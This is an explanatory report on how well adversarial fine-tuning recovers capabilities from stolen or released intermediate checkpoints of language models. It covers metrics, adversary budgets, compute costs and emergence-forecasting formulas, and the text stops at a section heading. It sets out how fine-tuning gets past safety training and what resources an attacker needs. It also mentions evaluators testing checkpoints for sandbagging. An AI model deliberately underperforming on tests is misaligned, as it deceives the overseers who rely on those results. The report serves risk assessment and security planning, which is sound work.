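# How much capability fine-tuning can recover from partly trained language models

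## What a partly trained model is and what it means to recover a capability

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts in small steps over weeks or months. Developers save copies of the weights during training so that they can measure progress and resume the run after a crash. Each copy is a checkpoint, and one saved before the planned training is complete is an intermediate checkpoint. Anyone who has the file can run the model or train it further, which practitioners call fine-tuning.

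A fine-tuning adversary is someone who holds a model's weights and trains them further to gain a harmful capability. The risk from such an adversary depends on how well the model performs after that further training. A developer who sees a half-trained model do badly on questions about, say, dangerous biology may therefore underestimate how much protection its weights need. Researchers mostly study this problem with harmless proxy tasks, such as school mathematics, programming or medical examinations, and it is not obvious how far those results carry over to harmful capabilities.

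### The stages of training

Few developers describe their training in full. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does so for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights (7B and 32B).

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, which for Olmo 3 is up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. A checkpoint from this stage produces fluent text and has a growing stock of facts and skills, but it doesn't reliably answer questions and may well follow a question with another question. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), the ZGCM Team tested 54 pretraining checkpoints of a 7B model by prompting alone. On MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, the average score was 26% for the earliest checkpoints, barely better than guessing.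 It rose to 48% near one trillion tokens, 57% near 2.5 trillion and 60% at the end, near 4.2 trillion. The model had gained most of its knowledge by 2.5 trillion tokens, but its scores on a programming test were still rising.

The learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, usually shrinks towards the end of a run. For Olmo 3 7B it fell to a tenth of its peak. A checkpoint from the middle of a run was therefore saved while the steps were still large, and the model tends to improve once they shrink. Ettinger and colleagues give the example of another open model, Marin 32B, whose average mathematics score was 25.8 before the learning rate decayed and 49.3 afterwards. The model also trained on 1.1 trillion more tokens in between, so the smaller steps explain only part of the gain.

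Mid-training, which some researchers call annealing, continues next-token training on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the total, rich in mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning. It raised the 7B model's mathematics average from 23.5 to 59.8 and its code average from 19.8 to 31.9, but its score on multiple-choice science questions rose only from 64.0 to 67.2. The largest gains were in the subjects the developers had chosen the data to improve. A large gain in mathematics is therefore no reason to expect one in virology, unless the mid-training text covers virology. A later checkpoint can also be worse at some tasks. When the developers next trained the model to handle longer documents, its mathematics average fell to 54.4.

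Post-training turns this base model into a product in three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on examples of desired answers. The reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, used about 2.3 million examples. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Finally, reinforcement learning (RL) trains it on its own attempts, scored by a reward function. On AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, the 32B model scored 66.2 after SFT, 70.7 after DPO and 72.5 after RL.

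Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, is not a separate stage here; safety prompts make up about 4% of the SFT set. The model scored 64.8 on the developers' safety tests after SFT and 68.8 after RL. A checkpoint from before post-training usually refuses few harmful requests, so an adversary has little refusal behavior to remove. But it also lacks the training in following instructions that makes a finished model convenient to use.

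### How someone comes to hold an unfinished model

Some developers publish intermediate checkpoints so that others can study how abilities develop. Ettinger and colleagues released all of theirs. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), a study of the order in which models acquire skills, used public checkpoints from several model families, including Pythia and LLM360's Amber. *Represented but misread* (2026) used checkpoints that developers had released after each post-training stage, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a release of checkpoints from pretraining to RL. *Amuro & Char* (Sun and Dredze, 2024), an experiment on fine-tuning at different points of pretraining, lists many of the older families with public checkpoints.

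| Model family | Weights | Pretraining tokens | Stages with public checkpoints | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B | 300B | Pretraining | Sun and Dredze |
| OLMo (first generation) | 1B, 7B | 3T, 2.5T | Pretraining | Sun and Dredze |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B | 4T (7B), 5T (13B) | Pretraining; SFT, DPO and RL for the 7B model | *What do Language Models Learn and When?*; Sun and Dredze; *Represented but misread* |
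| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | 5.9T, 5.5T | All | Ettinger and colleagues |
| LLM360 Amber and Crystal | 7B each | 1.3T (Crystal) | Pretraining | *What do Language Models Learn and When?*; Sun and Dredze |
| LLM360 K2 | 65B | 1.4T | Pretraining | Sun and Dredze |
| OpenLLaMA | 3B, 7B | 1T | Pretraining | Sun and Dredze |
| Baichuan 2 | 7B, 13B | 2.6T | Pretraining | Sun and Dredze |
| TinyLlama | 1B | 3T | Pretraining | Sun and Dredze |
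| RedPajama-INCITE | 7B | 1.2T | Pretraining | Sun and Dredze |
| BLOOM | 176B | 366B | Pretraining | Sun and Dredze |
| Apertus 1.5 | 8B | – | SFT, RL, DPO, final alignment | *Represented but misread* |
| ZGCM-1 | 7B | 4.2T | Pretraining, mid-training, post-training | *ZGCM-1* |
| Instella-MoE | – | – | All | *Instella-MoE Technical Report* |

When a partly trained model gains little from fine-tuning, the cause may be its model family rather than its stage of training. Sun and Dredze, for example, found that RedPajama-INCITE improved only slightly under fine-tuning and dropped it. Most publicly released partly trained models have little value to an adversary, because the finished version is usually public too, and stronger.

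Developers of closed models don't release weights, but a thief who breaks into the storage system, or an employee or contractor with access to it, may find only an unfinished copy. The Olmo 3 timetable suggests how likely that is. The 32B reasoning model took about 56 days to train, and about 47 of those were spent on the base model, so for more than four fifths of the run the newest copy had no post-training. Outside testers sometimes get early access too. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company let third parties test the refusals of an early snapshot, though permission to query a model does not give testers its weights.

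Evaluators also test unfinished models for reasons unrelated to theft. The ZGCM team used its checkpoint scores to adjust the data mixture and decide when to move to the next stage. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested nine checkpoints of an in-house 30B model on software-repair tasks to see which agent working habits improve during pretraining. Other developers test partly trained models for safety. xAI evaluated the safety of Grok 4.20 throughout training. Anthropic, according to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, included two partly trained snapshots when it checked dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in a technical report that developers watch for leading indicators of emerging capabilities. A warning during training leaves time to tighten security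 or prepare longer tests. However, most of these evaluations measure only what a checkpoint does as it stands, and an adversary can change it.

### Three meanings of "recover"

Fine-tuning can draw out an ability that a model has but does not show, restore one that later training suppressed, or teach one that the model never had. People use "recover" for all three, although they require very different amounts of training.

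The Olmo 3 developers found a clear example of a hidden ability. In a trial of mid-training data, they included special formatting markers that had not appeared in pretraining. The model then scored zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because it had begun to emit the markers in its answers and the scoring program could no longer parse them. The score was 49.43 with the same data without the markers, and 46.02 when the developers replaced the markers with ordinary text. The model that scored zero could therefore presumably still do the arithmetic.

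Sun and Dredze fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo 1B on 6,000 examples per task. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, every checkpoint did poorly when prompted, and later checkpoints did no better than earlier ones. After identical fine-tuning, the later checkpoints did better, so pretraining had evidently added something useful that prompting failed to reveal. The experiment cannot show whether fine-tuning drew out an ability the model already had or taught a new one that pretraining had made easier to learn.

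Safety training is usually thought to change a model's behaviour while leaving the suppressed capabilities in place, a view described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research. Evidence from attacks fits this view. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues note that earlier safeguards of this type consistently failed within several hundred fine-tuning steps, whereas their own models, trained on text without the dangerous subject, resisted for up to 10,000 steps.

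An invented example shows where the difference comes from. Three models all score zero on an examination about 2,000 side effects of medicines. Model A was trained on pharmacology textbooks but answers questions with more questions. Model B was trained on the same books and then learned to decline medical questions. Model C was never trained on the books. Suppose A and B each need only 300 examples of plain answering, at 100 tokens per example. That is 30,000 tokens, and the examples need not mention most of the side effects. For C, the fine-tuning text has to contain every fact, so the person training it also needs the textbooks. If each fact takes 20 passages of 100 tokens, C needs 4 million tokens, more than a hundred times as many. Doubling the number of side effects in the examination would double that figure but barely change the amount A and B need.

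One way to distinguish A and B from C is to fine-tune each model on half of the facts and test it on the other half. A and B will improve on the untrained half, while C will improve only by guessing better. This check works poorly for skills, because a model that first learns addition from the fine-tuning examples can also add numbers that weren't in them.

Fine-tuning an intermediate checkpoint usually both recovers abilities the model already has and teaches it new ones. An early checkpoint has little suppression to undo, but it has not yet seen much of the finished model's training text, so a good part of the fine-tuning is teaching. This affects which proxy tasks are informative. If a little fine-tuning recovers school mathematics, that is weak evidence that it would also recover the biology capabilities that worry evaluators, because school mathematics is largely a skill and much of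 the biology is specific knowledge.

### Uplift, recovered share and tokens to parity

Let B be a checkpoint's score before fine-tuning, F its score afterwards, and T the score of a stated reference model on the same test. Fine-tuning uplift is the plain difference:

U = F − B

Recovered share sets that difference against the gap between the checkpoint and the reference:

R = (F − B) / (T − B)

Suppose a checkpoint scores 25 before fine-tuning and 40 after it, an uplift of 15 points. The finished model scores 50 as released and 60 after the same fine-tuning. R is then 15/35, or 43%, against the fine-tuned finished model, and 15/25, or 60%, against the released model. Both figures are correct, but neither is of much use unless the report says which reference it uses.

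The fine-tuned finished model shows how much the adversary loses by holding an early copy instead of the final one, while the released model shows how close the adversary comes to what every customer already has. For dangerous capabilities, the released model is often a poor reference because refusals can lower its score, possibly below B, in which case R is meaningless. A version without safety training, which developers call "helpful-only", avoids this problem.

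The reference score can also change. The Olmo 3 developers continued RL on their 32B model for another 21 days after release, and its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. If fine-tuning had raised a hypothetical checkpoint's score from 10 to 30, it would have recovered 53% of the gap to the first version but only 34% of the gap to the second. An evaluator who tests in the middle of a run has no finished model to compare against, so T is a forecast, and any error in it leads to an error in R.

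B needs as much care as T. Sun and Dredze tested the final OLMo 1B checkpoint on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. It scored zero when it wrote its answers freely and 55.8% when they compared the probabilities it assigned to the permitted labels. After fine-tuning, the two methods gave about 87% and 88%, so the uplift for the same weights was 87 points with free writing and 32 with label probabilities. Small tests also add noise. With 50 questions, each one is worth two points, and in the invented example a two-point error in F shifts R by six to eight percentage points. R can exceed 100%, because specialised fine-tuning may carry a checkpoint past a general-purpose reference, and it can be negative if fine-tuning lowers the score. Judging the danger requires F as well as R, because a checkpoint can have a high R by recovering 90% of a harmless capability.

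Both measures describe a fixed amount of fine-tuning, whereas tokens to parity is the amount of fine-tuning text the checkpoint needs to match the reference. If the invented checkpoint reaches 40 after 10 million tokens and 50 after 100 million, its tokens to parity with the released model are 100 million. The fine-tuned finished model scores 60, so tokens to parity with it should be reported as "more than 100 million" rather than extrapolated from the curve. The report should also state whether repeated text counts. The ZGCM team reports ten passes over 19.46 billion tokens of SFT data, which could mean 19 billion tokens of training or about 195 billion. The number of distinct tokens determines how much text an adversary must find or write, and the number processed determines how much computing they must pay for.

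## Specifying the adversary and pricing the attack

Adversaries differ in how much text they can find and how much computing they can pay for. An evaluator should write down who the adversary is and what resources they have before running a test, because afterwards it is tempting to fit the description to the test.

### What to decide before the test

A description of the adversary starts with which checkpoint they have. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI was about to publish. That made sense for a release, since everyone would soon have an equivalent model. A thief takes the newest checkpoint that exists at the time of the theft, so the evaluator should assume the thief has the most capable checkpoint that will exist before the next test, even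 if only an earlier one is ready now.

Compute is easiest to compare in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is an hour of work by one graphics processor, the type of chip used to train these models. The total should include failed attempts as well as the final run, because an adversary who needs ten tries to find settings that work uses roughly ten times as much compute as one who needs a single try.

The effort needed to obtain in-domain data, meaning text or exercises about the dangerous subject, is harder to estimate. O'Brien and colleagues made two training passes over a ready-made collection of 24,453 biology documents, about 150 million distinct tokens. Wallace and colleagues combined public and internal datasets, and used another OpenAI model, o3, to plant errors in laboratory protocols for gpt-oss to find. They note that assembling some of this data probably takes more expertise than a novice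 has. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear how much the need for training data hinders attackers. It seems safer to assume that the adversary has the data unless there is a specific reason to think they can't get it.

Skill and software matter most for RL. SFT needs only examples and a fairly standard training program, whereas RL also needs a system for running and scoring the model's attempts. Wallace and colleagues had the system OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. An evaluator who tests only SFT is assuming that the adversary can't do RL, and should state that assumption.

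Time limits the attack. A large training run takes months even for someone who can pay for it, and a stolen model loses its advantage over public models as they improve.

The evaluator also has to decide what the thief took along with the weights. A full training checkpoint includes the optimizer state, which holds running averages of recent corrections to each weight that the training program uses to choose the next step. An adversary without it is probably not set back much. In O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining run of about 119,000 steps, the averages reached back only about 10 and 20 steps, so a resumed run would soon rebuild them. The original training text matters more. Public web text can replace much of it, but not the licensed or specially written material a developer may have added. And if a developer filtered out dangerous documents but kept them, a thief who finds that archive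 has a ready-made fine-tuning set.

The finished description can be short. For example, the adversary holds the 60% checkpoint of a 32B model, without the optimizer state or the training data. They have $2 million for computing, three experienced engineers, working RL software and six months. They can collect 100 million tokens on the subject but have no expert to write exercises.

### The adversaries in published tests

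O'Brien and colleagues compiled the settings of ten earlier studies in which researchers fine-tuned models to draw out biology knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. Nine came from groups led by Fan, Hu, Sheshadri, Che, Łucki, Qian, Muhamed, Tamirisa and Qi, and one from Deeb and Roger. The table gives the largest value each study reported for each setting. The last column multiplies steps by batch size, which is the number of examples per step. The result is an upper limit on the examples processed in any one experiment, because a study's largest step count and largest batch size may come from different experiments.

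| Study | Distinct examples | Batch size | Steps | Examples processed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Fan and colleagues | 20 | 4 | 15 | 60 |
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Qian and colleagues | 735 | 4 | 1,470 | 5,880 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 4 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
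| Muhamed and colleagues | 1,273 | 32 | 398 | 12,736 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 (305M tokens) |
| Wallace and colleagues | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported (seven-figure dollar budget, strong RL infrastructure) |

Steps alone are a poor measure of effort. Łucki and colleagues ran six times as many steps as Tamirisa and colleagues but may have processed less than a twentieth as many examples. Casper and colleagues note that researchers variously count tokens, steps, compute or effort. Tokens processed is the most useful unit for measuring the effort an attack takes. The table lists the full length of each run, and some of Qi and colleagues' runs continued much longer than a successful attack needed.

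Wallace and colleagues instead defined their adversary by its resources, which were technical expertise, strong RL infrastructure, the ability to collect in-domain data, and a compute budget of, for example, seven figures in dollars. As far as Casper and colleagues know, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Much of the public evidence on dangerous subjects therefore comes from small attacks, and a model that resists 16 steps of fine-tuning may still fail against an adversary with a million-dollar compute budget.

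Wallace and colleagues assumed that their adversary could not train a comparable model from scratch. They acknowledged that further pretraining might have drawn out more capability than RL did. If a model is unfinished, the obvious way to pretrain it further is to finish its training run.

### The cost of finishing the run

A single formula gives a good estimate of the computing required:

C = 6 × N × D

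C is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens still to process. For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights on each token, so for these models N is the number used per token.

The time then depends on the chip. Nvidia's H100 has a theoretical maximum of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at the usual precision, and 4 × 10¹⁴ is a realistic rate for this formula. At that rate, training a 6.9B model on 550 billion tokens should take about 15,800 GPU-hours, and O'Brien and colleagues put their own run of that size at about 15,600. (They measured a higher speed, 5.6 × 10¹⁴, but probably counted operations that the formula leaves out.)

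H100 rental prices have risen during 2026. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists an average of $2.80 an hour for March. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian news item on figures from Silicon Data, puts the price close to $3 in August. At the upper end, the cloud company Nebius raised its price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The table below uses $3 and $4.50.

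| Job | FLOP | H100-hours | Cost at $3 | Cost at $4.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a 7B model on 300M tokens | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 9 | $26 | $39 |
| Train a 7B model on a further 100B tokens | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 2,900 | $8,800 | $13,000 |
| Finish a 7B run with 2T tokens left | 8.4 × 10²² | 58,000 | $175,000 | $263,000 |
| Finish a 32B run with 2.75T tokens left | 5.3 × 10²³ | 367,000 | $1.1 million | $1.7 million |
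| Finish a half-done run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 174 million | $520 million | $780 million |

Small jobs tend to use the chips less efficiently. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 17 hours on two H200s, a newer chip, to train on 305 million tokens. That is about 34 GPU-hours, compared with the 9 the formula gives, and would cost about $180 at Nebius's H200 price of $5.40 per GPU-hour. Casper and colleagues suggest that attacks of thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. Either computing cost would stop almost nobody from fine-tuning a 7B model.

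Finishing the 7B run costs nearly 7,000 times as much as fine-tuning, but a small company could still afford it. It would take 19 days on the 128 H100s that O'Brien and colleagues used, and the contract that covered all their pretraining runs came to $476,000. If the adversary has that much money, the evaluator should treat the checkpoint as roughly as dangerous as the finished model will be, because a test that only fine-tunes the early checkpoint would understate the danger. The same applies to the half-finished 32B run, which the adversary imagined by Wallace and colleagues could also afford to finish.

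That adversary could not afford to finish the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP from halfway. Even $10 million would buy less than 2% of the remaining computing, enough to finish only from a checkpoint saved in the last 1% of the run. Finishing from halfway in four months would take about 60,000 H100s running continuously. Renting that many unnoticed would be difficult, and SemiAnalysis marks short-term H100 rental as sold out from February to April 2026. An evaluator can reasonably rule out criminals and most companies finishing the run, but not a state or a rival developer with its own data centres. For them too, the checkpoint is worth about as much as the finished model, minus the cost and time of completing it.

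An adversary may also do much better than fine-tuning by training briefly on carefully chosen text, as in Olmo 3's mid-training, without processing all the remaining tokens. Training a 7B model on 100 billion tokens of such text would cost about $9,000 to $13,000. For the largest run in the table, a similar share of the total compute, 2%, would cost $21 million to $31 million. Olmo 3 had finished pretraining before its mid-training, so a half-trained model might gain less. Still, if the adversary's budget covers such a run, the test should include some continued pretraining on the dangerous subject.

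### The open-weight alternative

An adversary who wants a capable model can download a finished open-weight one for free. A stolen checkpoint therefore adds risk only if it outperforms the best open-weight model when both get the same fine-tuning.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and 7 points.

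The gap varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months for a test of spatial reasoning about furniture assembly. Public tests may also understate the gap, by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, according to *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. The analysis adds that some companies that host open models may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is. An evaluator should probably treat four months as the low end and, where the subject allows, measure the gap directly.

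Suppose a company expects its next model to finish 12 points above the best open-weight model, and fine-tuning helps both models equally. If one of the company's checkpoints is still 15 points below the finished model after both have had the same fine-tuning, the adversary would do better to download the open model. If the checkpoint is only 5 points below, it is 7 points better than anything available for free. With small models, downloading an open model is usually the obvious choice. Someone could afford to finish the 7B run, but they would end up with a 7B model, and much stronger models are already public.

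The comparison is fair only if both models get the same fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the open-weight models they compared with their own model, gpt-oss, and they note that they therefore underestimated those models. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which was the safer error. An evaluator who also skips this fine-tuning will overstate how much risk a stolen checkpoint adds.

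General scores can also understate the risk a checkpoint adds. If the developer of the best open model filtered dangerous biology out of its training text, a weaker checkpoint without that filtering could still be more useful to an adversary. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying only on the comparison with the best open model, because a series of open models, each slightly more dangerous than the last, can reach a dangerous level. The evaluator should therefore report the checkpoint's fine-tuned score as well as its difference from the open model's score.

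### Testing with a stronger adversary than any real one

Evaluators rarely know much about the people who might steal a model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes how to test without that knowledge, by using a "bounding adversary" at least as dangerous as the real one. If the bounding adversary can't reach a dangerous level of capability, the real one shouldn't be able to either. The paper's example is a red team (people who play the attacker) of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who act alone. The team has more people than all the likely attackers combined, and each member is probably more skilled. Evaluators can judge whether the test is strong enough by comparing the two sides' labour and skill.

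But the team has to be stronger than the adversary in every respect that affects the result. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's most effective RL methods, which few attackers could match, but they acknowledge that a real adversary might have done better in other ways. Their training data were fairly small and had gaps. The hacking exercises, for example, covered cryptography well but included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were basic, and they did no further pretraining. Time can also be a weak point, since an excellent team with three weeks may achieve less than a competent one with a year.

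A bounding adversary is also more useful when it fails. If 100 contractors reach a dangerous level, the evaluator still doesn't know whether three people could. The evaluator can then repeat the test with a weaker team or protect the checkpoint as though three people could do it.

Better methods that appear after the test are harder to allow for. Redwood Research points out that training methods, or the software that helps a model plan and use tools, might improve enough to make a published model far more dangerous. No developer can assemble a team equal to the whole machine-learning research community. The proposed remedies are to forecast these improvements and repeat the tests as methods advance. A red team can read the same published research as a lone attacker, so repeated tests should keep up with that kind of adversary.

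Repeating a test helps most while the weights are still on the developer's servers, because the developer can then respond to a bad result. After a theft, a new test only shows how dangerous the stolen copy has become. The evaluator therefore has to forecast the methods an adversary could use until open-weight models catch up with the checkpoint. If the fine-tuned checkpoint would match today's best closed models, catching up would take about four months on Epoch AI's average, and six or seven for cyber capabilities. It would take longer if the checkpoint would surpass those models.

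## Estimating what supervised fine-tuning gains at each point in pretraining

SFT is the obvious first method for most adversaries to try because it is simpler to run than RL. To judge how useful a stolen checkpoint would be, an evaluator must know how much SFT would raise its score and how that gain changes during pretraining. Two early papers, both from 2024, studied this by fine-tuning a series of checkpoints from the same run. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) derived formulas that relate the fine-tuned score to the checkpoint's quality and the amount of fine-tuning data. Sun and Dredze compared the effects of fine-tuning on different tasks. Both papers used harmless tasks and models that are small by today's standards.

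### Fine-tuning lets weaker models succeed

Pretraining loss is the average error of a model's next-token predictions, measured in nats, a unit based on the natural logarithm. The loss falls smoothly during a run, but on many tests a model does no better than chance for a long time and then starts to improve. The loss at which the improvement starts is called the emergence point.

Snell and colleagues wanted to forecast whether a future model would succeed at a task on which every current model does no better than chance. They used public checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights, each pretrained on up to a trillion tokens. They tested the models on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). With a few solved examples in the prompt, the 3B checkpoints scored at or near chance on all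 four tests, while the 7B and 13B models rose above chance before their training ended. They then fine-tuned checkpoints of all three sizes on each task. They also fine-tuned the 3B checkpoints on random subsets of the fine-tuning data. For CoLA, the smallest subset contained less than a hundredth of the data.

After fine-tuning, scores still stayed flat before rising, but the rise began at a higher loss, and so in weaker models. More fine-tuning data moved this emergence point to a still higher loss. With all of CoLA's training data, it came before the study's earliest checkpoint, which had seen only 10 billion tokens. Checkpoints of different sizes with the same loss scored about the same, both before and after fine-tuning. An early checkpoint of a large model can therefore behave much like a late checkpoint of a small one, if both were trained on the same text.

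LoRA uses fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning because it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. On MMLU, even the smallest possible correction moved the emergence point about as far as full fine-tuning did. Prompting with five solved examples instead of none did not move it noticeably, and neither did prefix tuning, which trains an artificial prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, although Snell and colleagues suggest that hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt might. An evaluator therefore can't replace a fine-tuning test with a more careful prompt.

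### The two formulas

The first formula gives a checkpoint's score on one task:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the checkpoint's pretraining loss and E is the emergence point. While L is above E, the middle term is zero and the score is B, which is roughly what guessing earns. Below E, the score rises by A points for every nat that L falls. Snell and colleagues chose a straight line because they wanted to locate the bend, not to predict scores far beyond it. The formula is less reliable for those scores because the line passes 100% if L falls far enough.

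The second formula describes how fine-tuning data moves the bend:

E(D) = k × log(D)^α + C

D is the number of fine-tuning examples. C is the emergence point for a single example, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. The constants k and α determine how far E moves towards higher loss as D grows. If α is 1, each tenfold increase in D moves E by the same amount, and if α is larger, each one moves E further than the last.

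Snell and colleagues replaced E with E(D) in the first formula and fitted all the constants at once to the results of many fine-tuning runs, giving more weight to runs with little data. They then set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt to forecast the emergence point for models that haven't been fine-tuned. One version of the fit adds a constant to all fine-tuned scores, because even a model that can't do the task learns something trivial from the examples, such as which answer is most common. On GSM8K, always giving the most common training answer scores 2.6%.

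This example uses invented numbers for a four-option exam, where A is 80 points per nat, B is 25, k is 0.005, α is 2 and C is 1.80. For an adversary with 300 examples, the natural logarithm of the number of examples is 5.70. Squaring it gives 32.5, multiplying by k gives 0.16, and adding C gives an E of 1.96. For an adversary with 10,000 examples, the logarithm is 9.21 and E is 2.22. For a prompt with five examples, E is 1.81.

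| Checkpoint's pretraining loss | Score with a 5-example prompt | Score after 300 examples | Score after 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.10 | 25 | 25 | 35 |
| 1.90 | 25 | 30 | 51 |
| 1.75 | 30 | 42 | 63 |

Between the first checkpoint and the second, the prompted score doesn't change, but the score after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples rises by 16 points. A test with only 300 examples would show no uplift at the first checkpoint, although an adversary with 10,000 examples would gain 10 points. With 10,000 examples, the uplift grows from 10 points to 26 and then to 33, where it stays because the prompted and fine-tuned scores then rise at the same rate.

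The second formula can also be solved for the data an adversary needs. A checkpoint starts to gain when E(D) equals its loss, so

D = exp(((L − C) / k)^(1/α))

This comes to about 2,300 examples at a loss of 2.10 and about 90 at a loss of 1.90. The number of examples needed fell by a factor of about 25 while the model's prompted score stayed constant.

### How well the forecasts held up

Snell and colleagues fitted the formulas to the 3B checkpoints alone and compared the forecasts with the emergence points they found when they added the 7B and 13B models. They counted a forecast as successful if it was within 0.1 nats. To measure how far ahead the method can forecast, they left out more and more of the late 3B checkpoints until the forecasts failed.

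| Test | Forecast emergence point (nats) | Actual emergence point (nats) | Error (nats) | Furthest successful forecast, in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 0.041 | 4.3 times ahead |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 0.022 | 3.9 times ahead |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 0.003 | 1.9 times ahead |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 0.064 | 2.3 times ahead |

All four forecasts were correct to within 0.1 nats, but that is a generous tolerance. The team estimates from Meta's published curves that the 13B and 34B versions of Llama 2, which Meta trained on the same amount of text, differ by that much. In the invented example, 0.1 nats would correspond to 8 points. The CoLA error was also in the unsafe direction, because the ability emerged at a higher loss, and therefore earlier, than the formula predicted. The actual values for MMLU and CoLA lie outside the team's 90% uncertainty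 ranges, so an evaluator who fits these formulas should assume that such ranges are too narrow.

Within a single run, compute grows in proportion to the tokens processed, so a fourfold lead would mean forecasting the finished model from a checkpoint a quarter of the way through, and a twofold lead from the halfway point. Such a lead would be useful, but it is much smaller than the thousandfold lead OpenAI had reported for tasks on which models were already improving.

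The forecasts also depend heavily on how much data goes into the fit. Snell and colleagues drew two random samples of fine-tuning examples at each data size. On CommonsenseQA, the error was 0.035 nats when they used only the second sample but 1.56 when they used only the first, which is too large for the forecast to be useful. Leaving out the three smallest data sizes raised the error on the same test from 0.003 to 0.99. The GSM8K forecasts remained usable despite all of these omissions. An evaluator can't know in advance whether a dangerous task will behave like CommonsenseQA or GSM8K, so a fit to a handful of fine-tuning runs deserves little trust.

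MMLU has no proper training set, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned on its test questions and measured scores on its separate validation questions. Fine-tuning did not expose the models to the validation answers, but it did use many questions of the same origin and format, which an adversary in an obscure subject may not have. The scores are also not comparable with ordinary MMLU scores, which come from the test questions. An advantage of this setup is that the validation questions mostly cover other facts, so much of the improvement presumably came from knowledge the checkpoint already had. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning brings out existing abilities or speeds up a change that further pretraining would have caused.

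Snell and colleagues extrapolated from hundreds or thousands of fine-tuning examples down to the few in a prompt. An evaluator usually wants to extrapolate upward, from the examples at hand to the larger collection an adversary might assemble. The paper doesn't test the second formula in that direction, which is its most important gap for a security estimate. It is much safer to fine-tune on as much data as the adversary is assumed to have and use the formula only to fill in the checkpoints between those tested. Using the formula to set safety margins requires further allowances, which are worked out in a later section.

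The paper includes one trial with larger models and a harder task. When prompted, Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights solved at most 0.16% of APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Fine-tuning again moved the emergence point towards weaker models. The fitted formula predicted that, without fine-tuning, emergence would occur at about 325 billion weights. The uncertainty range was 250 to 500 billion by one method and 225 to 830 billion by another. The team had no larger Llama 2 model to check this prediction against.

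A limited literature search in October 2026 found no replication of the formulas on larger models, but the broader pattern recurs in a study of chess. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion weights, on records of human chess games and fine-tuned them on chess puzzles. Among models of the same size, the better pretrained ones consistently did better after SFT. Most of the study concerns RL, whose gains also grew with longer pretraining. Chess puzzles are very different from biology, but the experiment controls the pretraining data much more tightly than any study of ordinary language models could.

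### What a flat prompted score can hide

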